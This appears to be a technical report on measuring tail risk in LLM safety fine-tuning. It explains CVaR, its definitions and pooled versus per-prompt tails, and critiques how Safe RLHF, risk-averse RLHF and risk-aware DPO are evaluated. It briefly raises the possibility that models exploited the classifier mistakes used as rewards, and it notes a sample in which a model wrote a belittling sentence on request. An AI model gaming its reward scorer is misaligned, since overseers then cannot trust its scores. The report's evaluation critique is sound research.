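# Testing tail-risk alignment claims: why average scores are not enough, what to measure instead, and how many samples it takes

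## Tail-risk objectives and what an average leaves out

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers turn one into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples or feedback to make its responses more helpful and less harmful. Most fine-tuning methods are designed to improve the average response. A smaller group is designed to improve the worst responses, such as the one answer in ten thousand that tells a patient to take a lethal dose. These methods use mathematics from finance, where a fund manager wants to know what a portfolio would lose in a very bad month as well as what it earns in an ordinary one.

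The case for examining a model's worst outputs rests largely on scale. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) argues that when people query models billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behavior will occur. At a billion queries a day, a harm with a probability of one in ten million per query would occur about a hundred times daily, yet it would barely change an average score. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that, in evaluation generally, an excellent average can conceal rare and severe failures. A paper that claims to have improved the tail therefore needs evidence about the tail.

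### Rewards, costs and judges

The standard way to fine-tune on feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, describe its three usual stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on high-quality example responses. They then sample several responses to each prompt, ask people which ones they prefer, and train a reward model on the answers. The reward model is a learned function $r(x,y)$ that scores response $y$ to prompt $x$, with higher scores for better responses. In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model $\pi$ to maximize

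$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's response probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Because the first term is an expectation, the objective is risk-neutral, meaning that a one-point gain on an already good response counts as much as a one-point gain on a terrible one.

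Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which puts the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

This formula depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes no predictions, so the comparisons cannot determine each prompt's zero point. The curve also flattens as the reward gap grows. A gap of 5 implies that people prefer the better response 99.3% of the time, and a gap of 10 implies 99.995%, so it would take a great many comparisons to tell these apart. Preference data therefore provide little information about how much worse a terrible response is than a bad one, which matters for measuring a tail.

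Some methods score harm separately. Safe RLHF, as described in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), learns a reward model from judgments of helpfulness and a cost model $c(x,y)$ from judgments of harmfulness, with higher costs for more harmful responses. It then maximizes expected reward while keeping expected cost below a limit. Because that limit still applies to an average, very safe responses can offset harmful ones. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) also raises this objection.

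Testing the finished model also requires a scorer. The scorer can be a reward or cost model, a classifier that labels responses as harmful or harmless, a person, or another language model prompted to act as a judge. Judges often see two models' responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The judge win rate of model B over model A is the share of prompts on which the judge picks B's response, usually with ties counted as half a win.

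### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Two statistics describe the bad end of a distribution of scores. For a cost $C$, the value at risk (VaR) is the score at the boundary of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)=\min\{c:\;P(C\le c)\ge 1-\alpha\}.$$

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost inside that worst fraction. Sort all outcomes from cheapest to most expensive, cut off the last $\alpha$ of them, and take the mean of the piece. With $Q_C(q)$ for the cost at quantile $q$ of the sorted outcomes,

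$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}Q_C(q)\,dq.$$

For a reward $R$ the bad end is the low end, and the formulas turn round:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R)=\min\{r:\;P(R\le r)\ge\alpha\},\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{0}^{\alpha}Q_R(q)\,dq.$$

A developer wants a low CVaR of cost or a high CVaR of reward. If the reward is the cost with its sign reversed, the two CVaRs differ only in sign. Chittepu and colleagues treat the mean and CVaR as special cases of spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of the quantiles. The mean gives every quantile the same weight, while CVaR puts all its weight on the worst $\alpha$. At $\alpha=1$, CVaR equals the mean.

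Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a second way to write CVaR, as the solution of a small optimization problem. In the notation used here it reads, for costs and for rewards,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\zeta}\Big\{\zeta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\zeta)_+\big]\Big\},\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta-R)_+\big]\Big\},$$

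where $(t)_+$ equals $t$ when $t$ is positive and 0 otherwise. To see why the cost version works, imagine raising the threshold $\zeta$ a little. The first term grows by that amount, and the second shrinks by that amount times $P(C>\zeta)/\alpha$. The two effects cancel when exactly a fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes lies above the threshold, which is to say at the VaR. One minimization therefore yields both numbers, and nobody needs to know the VaR beforehand. With a sample of $n$ scores, an ordinary average replaces the expectation. The form also suits training by gradient descent, and Liu and colleagues use it that way: they let a small neural network predict the threshold while the language model learns.

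Papers use the same Greek letters for different quantities. Here $\alpha$ denotes the fraction of worst outcomes, so $\alpha=0.01$ means the worst 1%. Liu and colleagues follow the same convention. Rockafellar and Uryasev write $\beta=0.99$ for this level and use $\alpha$ for the threshold where the tail begins. In their later work, $\alpha$ is the confidence level, typically 0.95 or 0.99. A "CVaR at 0.95" may therefore refer to the worst 5% of outcomes in one paper and the worst 95% in another, and the second quantity is close to the mean of all outcomes.

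### Two models with the same average

Suppose a cost model scores two models without error. Model A has a cost of 1 on every response, perhaps for mild rudeness. Model B has a cost of 0 on 99% of its responses and 100 on the remaining 1%. Both have a mean cost of 1. B wins a pairwise comparison whenever its response has zero cost, so its win rate is 99%. The CVaR at $\alpha=0.01$ is 1 for A and 100 for B.

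B's CVaR depends heavily on the tail level $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.05$, the worst 5% of B's responses consists of the harmful 1% and another 4% with zero loss, so the CVaR is $(0.01\times100+0.04\times0)/0.05=20$. At $\alpha=0.1$ it is 10. For $\alpha\le0.01$ it is 100, because every response in that tail is harmful. A's CVaR is 1 at every level. Reporting CVaR at a single large $\alpha$ can therefore make B look much milder than it is.

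B also shows a problem with how many texts define CVaR, as the mean of all outcomes at or beyond the VaR. This definition is correct for continuous scores, but Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (another name for CVaR), warn that the common definitions can differ when the distribution has jumps. B's VaR at 1% is 0, since 99% of its responses have a cost of 0 or less. Every response has a cost of at least 0, so the mean cost at or above the VaR is 1, the plain average of all responses. Averaging only the responses strictly above the VaR gives 100, which happens to be correct at 1% but is wrong at 5%, where the true value is 20.

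In *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) solve the problem by splitting the tied outcomes at the boundary so that exactly a fraction $\alpha$ enters the average. The integral and the minimization formula above both do this automatically. For B at 1%, any threshold between 0 and 100 gives $\zeta+100\times0.01\times(100-\zeta)=100$. This matters in language-model testing because a harmful-or-harmless classifier and a judge that awards whole points both produce such ties, and any finite sample is discrete anyway.

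*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that examples like model B exist for practically any limit on an average. Let $\mu$ be a limit on the mean of a nonnegative cost, and let $\tau$ be a severity threshold above $\mu$. For every probability $\alpha$ with $\alpha\tau<\mu$, there is a cost whose mean is within the limit but which exceeds $\tau$ with probability at least $\alpha$. The proof constructs a cost that is slightly above $\tau$ with probability $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise. Setting $\mu=1$, $\tau=99$ and $\alpha=0.01$ gives model B.

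When costs cannot be negative, the average does limit the CVaR. The worst $\alpha$ of outcomes cannot contribute more than the entire mean, so the CVaR lies between the mean and the mean divided by $\alpha$. For a mean of 1 and the worst 1%, that range is 1 to 100, and A and B are at its two ends. The upper limit is very loose, and it disappears if the scorer can also assign negative costs, as a learned cost model may, because good scores can then cancel bad ones of any size.

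Win rates discard even more information than averages, because a judge's choice records which response is better but not by how much. If B's harmful responses each had a harm score of 2 instead of 100, its mean would fall to 0.02 and its CVaR at 1% would fall to 2, but its win rate would stay at 99%. If the score were a million, the mean would rise to 10,000 and the CVaR to a million, and the win rate would still be 99%. Win rates also count against the right fix, since a developer who replaced B with A would eliminate every severe harm but lose 99% of the comparisons.

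The share of safe responses, another common summary, depends on where the tester draws the line between safe and unsafe. B is safe 99% of the time whether the limit is a cost of 0.5 or 10, but A is never safe at the first limit and always safe at the second. One minus this share is a rare-harm frequency, $P(C>\tau)$, the probability that a response to a prompt from a stated distribution is harmful beyond a threshold $\tau$. $P(C>\tau)\le\alpha$ holds exactly when $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)\le\tau$.

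Entesari and Fazlyab build their training method on a constraint of this type. They limit the fraction of safety examples on which fine-tuning makes the desired safe completion less likely by more than a set amount. This controls how often the drop exceeds that amount, but not by how much. A limit on CVaR is stricter. Because CVaR is never below VaR, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le\tau$ also guarantees that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of costs exceed $\tau$.

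### Three different tails

So far, this report has pooled all of a model's responses. But a response depends on both the prompt and chance, since a model usually samples its words at random and can answer the same question differently each time. "The worst 1%" can therefore refer to responses across many prompts or to repeated responses to one prompt, and existing research is divided the same way. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) separates work that estimates rare-event probabilities over a distribution of inputs from work that estimates how likely a harmful completion is for one fixed prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* is in the second group, and criticizes current safety evaluations for looking mainly at which inputs elicit harm.

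Let $X$ be a prompt drawn from $D$ and $Y$ a response that the model samples for it.

The pooled tail consists of the worst outcomes among all responses to all prompts taken together:

$$T_{\text{pooled}}=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(c(X,Y)\big),\qquad X\sim D,\;Y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid X).$$

The per-prompt tail consists of the worst responses to one fixed prompt $x$ when the model answers it repeatedly. Each prompt has its own CVaR, and a common summary is the mean over prompts:

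$$T_{\text{per-prompt}}=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(c(X,Y)\mid X\big)\Big].$$

The prompt tail consists of the prompts on which the model does worst on average. Here one first averages over responses and then looks at the tail of those averages:

$$T_{\text{prompt}}=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(m(X)\big),\qquad m(x)=\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[c(x,Y)].$$

An example with 100 equally likely prompts shows how much these can differ. A harmful response has a loss of 100 and any other response has a loss of 0. In case one, one prompt always produces a harmful response and the other 99 never do. In case two, every prompt produces a harmful response 1% of the time. The tail level is $\alpha=0.01$.

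| | Case one: one prompt always elicits harm | Case two: every prompt elicits harm 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 1 | 1 |
| Rare-harm frequency | 1% | 1% |
| Pooled CVaR | 100 | 100 |
| Mean per-prompt CVaR | 1 | 100 |
| CVaR of prompt means | 100 | 1 |

In both cases 1% of all responses are harmful, so the pooled CVaR is 100. In case one the bad prompt has a CVaR of 100 and each of the other 99 has a CVaR of 0, so the average is 1. In case two the worst 1% of responses to each prompt are the harmful ones, so every prompt has a CVaR of 100. The highest prompt mean is instead larger in case one, where the bad prompt has a mean of 100 and the others have a mean of 0. In case two every prompt has a mean of 1.

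The two cases need different fixes. In case one, a developer can find the prompt that causes the harm and train on it or block it. In case two, no particular prompt is responsible, and a user who asks any question often enough will eventually get a harmful response. A test that samples one response per prompt and finds a single harmful response among the hundred cannot distinguish the two cases. It can estimate the pooled tail, but estimating the per-prompt tail requires repeated responses to the same prompt.

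For costs at the same $\alpha$, the pooled CVaR is never smaller than either of the other two quantities. Pooling uses a single threshold $\zeta$ for all prompts, while the per-prompt version uses the threshold that minimizes each prompt's own formula, which can only lower the result. The prompt tail averages the costs of the responses to each prompt, which can only pull extreme values inward. So if the pooled CVaR is low, the other two are at least as low. The reverse is far from true, as the mean per-prompt CVaR of 1 in case one shows. Because it averages over prompts, it can hide a disastrous prompt just as a mean cost can hide a disastrous response.

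Published training objectives target different tails. Liu and colleagues maximize the mean per-prompt CVaR, with a threshold that depends on the prompt. Chaudhary and colleagues' algorithm takes one quantile across a whole batch of responses, so it is closer to the pooled tail. Chittepu and colleagues also work with costs pooled over prompts and responses. To judge whether an experiment supports a method's claim, readers need to check that the reported statistic measures the tail the method targets, or that the paper explains the difference.

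It also matters which score has the tail. Liu and colleagues apply CVaR to the regularized reward,

$$G(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

which subtracts a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The penalty depends on the model under training, so two models can receive different values of $G$ for the very same words. That is reasonable in a training objective. As evidence about harm it would be hard to interpret, and a comparison of tails should use the raw cost or reward.

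Pooling puts responses to different prompts on one scale, but the within-prompt comparisons used to train reward models don't set a common zero point across prompts. If a reward model scores everything about bereavement ten points below everything about cooking, the pooled tail fills up with decent answers about bereavement. The difference between two models' per-prompt CVaRs avoids this problem because the offset shifts both models' CVaR on a given prompt equally. A pooled tail makes most sense with a scorer whose scores mean the same thing on every prompt.

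### Worst groups and single tokens

Some tests replace the tail with a worst-group criterion. The tester divides the prompts into groups $g$ in advance, for example by topic or language, and reports the highest group mean, $\max_g\,\mathbb{E}[c(X,Y)\mid X\in g]$. This measure is coarser than the prompt tail, and its value depends on the grouping. In case one above, ten groups of ten prompts would give a worst-group cost of 10, even though the worst prompt has a cost of 100.

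Other methods apply a risk measure at each token (a word or word fragment) that the model produces. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these nested measures with static ones, which apply to the score of the whole response. A nested CVaR is calculated backward from the end of the response, by taking the CVaR of the values that could follow each token and using the result in the calculation for the token before.

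Suppose a response receives a harm score of 100 only if two successive tokens both go wrong, each with a probability of 10%, and otherwise scores 0. The harm has a probability of 1%, and the static CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is 10. The nested CVaR at the same level is 100, because the wrong first token makes up the worst tenth of first tokens, and the worst tenth of continuations after it scores 100. If instead the first token is irrelevant and the second goes wrong with a probability of 1%, the nested CVaR drops to 10, although the final scores have the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues note this property when they say that nested measures are not law-invariant. A tester therefore cannot compute a nested risk from final scores alone. The loss function of Zhang and colleagues also applies the risk measure to the trained model's deviation from its reference model, so it measures the risk of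 drift and reflects harmful content only indirectly.

### When an average is informative

When a distribution shifts without changing shape, the change in its average also gives the change in its tail. If model B's costs have the same distribution as model A's, shifted down by 0.3, then every quantile, the mean, and the CVaR at every level fall by 0.3. The mean is then the better statistic to report, because it uses all the data and we can estimate it more precisely from a sample.

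Rockafellar and Uryasev show in their 1999 paper that for normally distributed losses, the CVaR equals the mean plus a constant times the standard deviation. At $\alpha=0.01$ the constant is about 2.67. If fine-tuning leaves the standard deviation unchanged, the mean and the CVaR change by the same amount. If it changes the standard deviation, they can move in opposite directions. For example, a model with a mean cost of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 has a CVaR of about 3.7. If fine-tuning lowers the mean to 0.5 but raises the standard deviation to 2, the CVaR rises to about 5.8.

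A weaker condition still guarantees that the mean and every CVaR improve, or at least do not worsen. Chittepu and colleagues require first-order stochastic dominance, which for costs means that the new model is no more likely than the old one to exceed any given cost. Neither of the equal-mean models A and B dominates the other, because B is less likely to exceed a cost of 0.5 but more likely to exceed a cost of 50. A tester cannot infer dominance from the mean and has to examine the highest costs, because the condition covers them too.

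Neither shortcut suits tail-focused fine-tuning well, because the method is meant to change the shape of the distribution by improving the worst outcomes more than the rest, perhaps at some expense to ordinary responses. If such a method halved the cost of B's harmful responses from 100 to 50 and raised the cost of its clean responses by 0.5 each, the CVaR at 1% would fall from 100 to 50, while the mean would move from 1 to 0.995.

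## Methods tested mainly with averages and win rates

Several methods meant to prevent severe harm are still tested mainly with averages, win rates and classification scores. Sometimes this evidence fits the claim, because the claim is itself about an average. Safe RLHF is the clearest example, and several later methods build on it.

### Safe RLHF and limits on expected cost

The cost model in *Safe RLHF* (2023), which scores harm separately from helpfulness, has a meaningful zero: unsafe responses should have positive costs and safe ones negative costs. Ideally no response would ever have a positive cost. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that this is hard to achieve with neural networks, because the requirement covers every response the model could possibly write. Safe RLHF limits the expected cost instead. In the form that *Safe Inference-Time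 Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives, with $d$ for the limit, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le d.$$

Training converts the limit into a penalty weight $\lambda$ on harm. In each round, the language model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers. A reinforcement learning step then adjusts the language model to increase the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. Afterwards, the algorithm estimates the expected cost with a moving average of the cost model's outputs, and raises $\lambda$ if the estimate is above $d$ or lowers it if the estimate is below.

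Suppose the limit is 0, and a model has a cost of −1 on 99% of its responses and 50 on the other 1%. Its average cost is −0.49, which is within the limit, so the algorithm lowers $\lambda$ and puts less weight on harm, even though the CVaR at 1% is 50.

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object that the adjustable penalty weight satisfies the limit only on average over training. They replace it with a fixed weight $\lambda$ and the penalty $\lambda\max\{\mathbb{E}[c]-d,\,0\}$, which applies only when the expected cost exceeds the limit $d$. They prove that if rewards never exceed $R_{\max}$ in absolute value, a weight of at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$ keeps the optimal model's expected cost at most $\epsilon$ above the limit. They acknowledge that this enforces safety in expectation, not for each response.

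Their cost is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a response is unsafe. If those estimates are accurate, the expected cost equals the frequency of unsafe responses, so a limit of 0.01 allows 1% of responses to be unsafe, no matter how severe the harm. In their main human evaluation, people preferred the new model in about 60% of comparisons, both for helpfulness and for harmlessness. This supports the claim that the model usually gives better answers, but it doesn't show how bad the answers were in the other 40%.

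High-confidence Safe RLHF addresses sampling error. An expected cost estimated from limited data may fall below the limit by luck. Chittepu and several colleagues therefore added a safety test in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025). They train the model, estimate its cost on data they kept aside, and release it only if it passes. For a small error probability $\delta$ that the developer chooses, the guarantee has the form

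$$\Pr\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le d\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

In the guarantee "safe with high probability", the probability is over the random sample of data, and the quantity being bounded is the mean cost, so the guarantee does not limit the tail. Model B from the earlier example has a cost of 100 on 1% of its responses and 0 on the rest. On 10,000 test responses, its average cost would be about 1, with a standard error of about 0.1, so it would pass a limit of 1.5 with high confidence even though its CVaR at 1% is 100. The paper reports that both learned scorers and a GPT judge rated its models more helpful and less harmful than Safe RLHF's, which fits its claim about average cost.

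### Risk-averse RLHF

Chaudhary and colleagues changed the objective itself, from the mean reward to its CVaR. They presented risk-averse RLHF at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2024, before the other risk-averse methods discussed below appeared. They start from a model that they have already fine-tuned on positive examples. Each training iteration then has four steps:

1. Draw 128 prompts and let the current model write one completion for each.
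2. Score every completion with a fixed reward model.
3. Sort the completions by score and keep the $B_0$ lowest, whichever prompts they came from.
4. Update the language model on those completions alone, using the usual reward minus a KL penalty.

At first $B_0$ is the whole batch, because a model that trains only on failures has few successes to learn from. After 30 iterations the algorithm begins to discard the best completions at a constant rate, until it keeps only a fraction $\alpha$ of the batch. It reaches that level 95% of the way through training.

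Chaudhary and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 40% for a task with film reviews and 20% for a task with toxic comments, so the final batches keep 52 and 26 of 128 completions. On the review task, which has 194 iterations, the algorithm reaches 40% only at iteration 185, and near iteration 107 it still keeps 90 completions. These tails are broad, so the experiments trained the model on the poorer part of its output, and most of those completions were not rare. Liu and colleagues find no generally accepted procedure for choosing $\alpha$ in any of the fields that use CVaR, so there is no standard to judge these values against.

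The algorithm also doesn't distinguish a bad prompt from an unlucky completion, since each prompt gets only one completion. The prompt matters a great deal in these experiments because the model continues a text that someone else began. In the review task, it receives up to 64 tokens of a film review and has to finish it with a positive sentiment. Two other tasks ask for non-toxic continuations, one of comments from Wikipedia discussion pages (the Jigsaw dataset) and one of web text (RealToxicityPrompts). A sentiment classifier scores the reviews and a toxicity classifier scores the comments. The same classifiers served as reward models in training, so the tests can't show whether a model learned to exploit their mistakes.

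The main results are average scores for GPT-2, a small model with 117 million parameters. Higher scores are better, and the standard deviation over three training runs is in brackets.

| | Reviews (prompt score ≤ −2.5) | Jigsaw (prompt score ≤ +5) | RealToxicityPrompts (prompt score ≤ +5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Fine-tuned on positive examples | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
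| RLHF | −1.16 (0.37) | 1.69 (0.03) | 2.56 (0.08) |
| Risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 (0.51) | 2.06 (0.06) | 2.83 (0.05) |

The paper describes these as tail results, and the column headings show which tail it means. The authors took a random sample of 5,000 test prompts, scored each prompt by itself, selected the prompts below a cutoff, and averaged the scores of the model's completions. With $s(X)$ for the prompt's own score, the number in the first column is

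$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(X,Y)\;\big|\;s(X)\le-2.5\,\big].$$

This is a mean over hard prompts. The prompts are chosen before the model generates any completions, so the mean includes good completions of hard prompts and leaves out bad completions of easy ones. A CVaR of the outputs would instead average over the worst completions, whether their prompts were hard or easy.

If the hard prompts make up a fraction $p$ of the test set, the CVaR of the reward at level $p$ cannot be higher than the mean reward over those prompts, because CVaR averages the worst outcomes and no other group of that size can have a lower mean. The review cutoff covers at least 7% of prompts, since 1,822 of the 25,000 test prompts score below an even stricter cutoff of −2.8. The hard-prompt mean of −0.44 is therefore an upper limit on the CVaR at that level, and the real figure could be much lower.

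The risk-averse model could even have the worse tail. Suppose the RLHF model had scored exactly −1.16 on every hard prompt, while the risk-averse model had scored −3 on 40% of them and 1.27 on the rest. Both averages would match the table, but the risk-averse model's worst outputs would be far worse than the RLHF model's. I have no reason to think this happened, but the averages alone can't rule it out.

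The paper's histograms of output scores give some reason to doubt so extreme a split, since they shift upward most for the risk-averse model.

The review result is also uncertain because the three training runs of each method varied widely. The gap between the two methods is 0.72, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 1.8. The toxicity gaps are smaller, at 0.36 and 0.27, but they are five to ten times their standard errors.

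On the toxicity tasks, however, the cutoff of +5 hardly selects a tail. The scores range well beyond 0 and 1, which suggests that they are the classifier's log-odds with the sign reversed. If so, +5 corresponds to a toxicity probability of 0.7%, and the "tail" contains every prompt that the classifier considers more toxic than that. Half the prompts in each test set are toxic by design, and nearly all of these must fall below the cutoff.

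The averages for RealToxicityPrompts allow a rough check of how many test prompts fall below the cutoff. Unmodified GPT-2 scores 3.58 over all test prompts and 1.62 over those below the cutoff. If its completions of the remaining prompts average between 5 and 6, the group below the cutoff makes up between 42% and 55% of the test set. The toxicity columns therefore measure the models on roughly the harder half of the prompts.

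The paper also reports some averages over all prompts, each from a single training run. On RealToxicityPrompts, risk-averse RLHF raises the overall mean by 0.29, from 4.29 to 4.58, and the mean below the cutoff by 0.39. The larger gain on hard prompts is expected from this method. The gain in the overall mean is more surprising, because ordinary RLHF maximizes that mean and should score higher on it if both methods train to completion under the same KL penalty.

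One possible explanation is that training moved the risk-averse model further from its starting point to increase reward. Its perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to a fixed sample of good text, is 47.4 on the review task, against 44.3 for RLHF. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the increase to more aggressive adjustments. When they lowered $\alpha$ from 40% to 20%, the mean reward over all prompts rose from 1.57 to 1.76, and perplexity rose from 46.3 to 48.6. An RLHF run with a weaker KL penalty might have achieved some of the same gains, but the paper does not include one, so a general shift in scores remains a possible explanation.

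Chaudhary and colleagues go beyond averages in their figures, with histograms that show each model's whole distribution of output scores, including the low end. Their quantile plots order the prompts from worst to best and show the average completion score at each point. Risk-averse RLHF has its largest advantage on the worst prompts. The histograms come closest to direct evidence about the tail of the outputs, but the worst 1% of 5,000 completions is only 50 completions, which are hard to see on a chart. Averaging those 50 scores would have given the CVaR at 1% without any new experiment.

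In a test on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the mean score on hard review prompts was also higher with the risk-averse method (−1.11) than with RLHF (−1.51). This result comes from one training run. Because of tight hardware limits, the batches held 8 completions instead of 128, and training covered only 70% of the data.

The experiments support the claim that risk-averse RLHF improves average sentiment and toxicity scores on unpromising prompts. The paper's broader aim is to prevent rare but significant harms, and the tasks are a limitation here. In one published example, the prompt complains about an awful film with a stupid plot, and the risk-averse model continues that the acting was fantastic. The sentiment score rises from −2.99 for the prompt to +0.69 for the completion, which is a large improvement, but a negative film review is not a severe harm.

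### Risk-aware DPO and stepwise alignment

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on pairs of responses, without a separate reward model, to make the response people preferred more probable relative to the other. Zhang and colleagues added a nested risk measure to this method in their paper on risk-aware DPO. This was difficult partly because people's preferences apply to whole responses, while a nested measure requires a value after every token. The researchers rewrote the measure's recursion so that each step includes the text and the reward accumulated so far, and derived a loss that requires only preference pairs.

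The same group used this loss again and made a much stronger claim about tails. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* that their method significantly suppresses improbable but high-impact unsafe responses. They begin with Safe RLHF's problem, maximizing reward under a limit on cost, and replace the expected future values with nested risk values. The practical algorithm first fine-tunes a model on pairs in which annotators marked the more helpful response, then fine-tunes the resulting model on pairs in which they marked the more harmless one. In a variant, the authors give harmlessness a large fixed weight in the second stage and then average the parameters of the two models.

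The risk measure enters through a term that compares the model in training, $\pi$, with the model from the previous stage, $\pi_0$. For a response $y$ it is

$$D(x,y)=\sum_{t}\Phi_{z\sim\pi_0}\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_0(z\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi(z\mid x,y_{<t})}\right),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the response up to position $t$, $z$ is a possible next token and $\Phi$ is the risk measure. If $\Phi$ is the mean, each term is the KL divergence between the two models at that position. If $\Phi$ is CVaR, only the most extreme log-ratios count.

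The paper also tests the entropic risk measure, $\frac{1}{\mu}\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\mu C}]$ for a cost $C$, which includes all outcomes but gives exponentially more weight to higher-cost ones. For model B, whose mean cost is 1, the measure is 1.7 at $\mu=0.01$ and 54 at $\mu=0.1$.

As in risk-aware DPO, this term measures drift rather than harm. The paper's theory links the two only for the optimal model, where the log-ratio equals the risk-adjusted future cost, up to a scale factor and a constant, so an extreme log-ratio would indicate an extreme cost. During training, the ratio shows only how far the token probabilities have moved. The extremes are also taken over possible next tokens, not finished responses, and the annotators' labels are comparisons, which contain little information about severity. The experiments therefore have to show whether the method suppresses rare, severe harm.

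For risk-aware DPO this matters less, because its stated purpose is to control drift.

### What 83 prompts and a judge can show

Zhang and colleagues tested safety on 83 prompts from the Safe RLHF study, which cover eight categories, including crime, privacy and physical harm. They had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, score the responses. They report win rates against the starting model, average harmlessness scores for each category, and boxplots of the scores. Their method does better than Safe RLHF and than SACPO, a similar two-stage method without a risk measure, and its scores are less spread out.

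The win rates and averages support the claim that its responses are usually safer. The boxplots are better evidence about the tail, because a narrower spread around an equal or higher average normally means that the low scores have improved too. But the box covers only the middle half of the scores, and each category has only about ten prompts, so with one response per prompt the worst tenth of a category is a single response.

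Safe RLHF uses prompts that were collected because they readily provoke unsafe answers. A failure on one of them therefore isn't a rare event, and the failure rate has no known relationship to the rate in ordinary use. The sample is also small. Even if all 83 responses had been harmless, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of 3.5% on such prompts.

The scores also call for caution because several published responses from the SACPO variant with averaged parameters break down into repeated phrases or strings of hashtags. A judge might mark these down for incoherence, which would widen the gap in harmlessness scores without any difference in harm. In another published sample, the new method's variant with averaged parameters was asked for a sentence that subtly belittles someone's intelligence, and it wrote one and then advised against using it.

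The paper also includes a two-dimensional map of the models' outputs, on which the new method separates helpful from harmful content more cleanly. Such a map does not show how often harm occurs or how severe it is.

### Equal F1 scores with different errors

The second experiment uses a benchmark called R-Judge and a different base model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *R-Judge* (2024) describes the benchmark as a test of how well models recognize risks in records of what AI agents did, but Zhang and colleagues present it as a test of whether a model stays safe over long conversations. According to *StepGuard* (2026), each record contains a user's instruction, the agent's actions and the feedback from its environment, along with a safety label. The model under test reads the record and judges whether it is safe. This skill is useful for a monitor, but a model could have it and still write harmful responses.

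The reported percentages are consistent with 200 unsafe and 214 safe records, or 414 of the 569 in the full benchmark. Every recall (the share of unsafe records that the model flags) is a multiple of 0.5%, and every specificity (the share of safe records that it clears) is a multiple of 1/214. The last row of the table adds a trivial strategy for comparison.

| | F1 | Unsafe records missed (of 200) | Safe records flagged (of 214) |
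|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.0% | 72 | 129 |
| Risk-aware DPO, CVaR | 60.3% | 55 | 136 |
| SACPO | 62.5% | 34 | 165 |
| Stepwise alignment, entropic | 68.7% | 18 | 148 |
| Stepwise alignment, CVaR | 68.8% | 38 | 109 |
| Flag every record | 65.1% | 0 | 214 |

The F1 score combines the two kinds of error. With $TP$ for unsafe records flagged, $FN$ for unsafe records missed and $FP$ for safe records flagged,

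$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

Misses and false alarms count equally in the denominator of F1. The two versions of stepwise alignment have almost the same F1, but the CVaR version misses 38 unsafe records while the entropic version misses 18, and the CVaR version raises 39 fewer false alarms. The entropic version is the better monitor if missing an unsafe record is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm, and in most safety applications it is probably far worse than that.

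The CVaR version flagged 271 records as unsafe and the entropic version flagged 330, which fits poorly with the paper's description of the CVaR version as the more conservative one. The paper also notes that the CVaR version does relatively well on finance and programming records, where mistakes may be expensive, but that comparison also uses F1.

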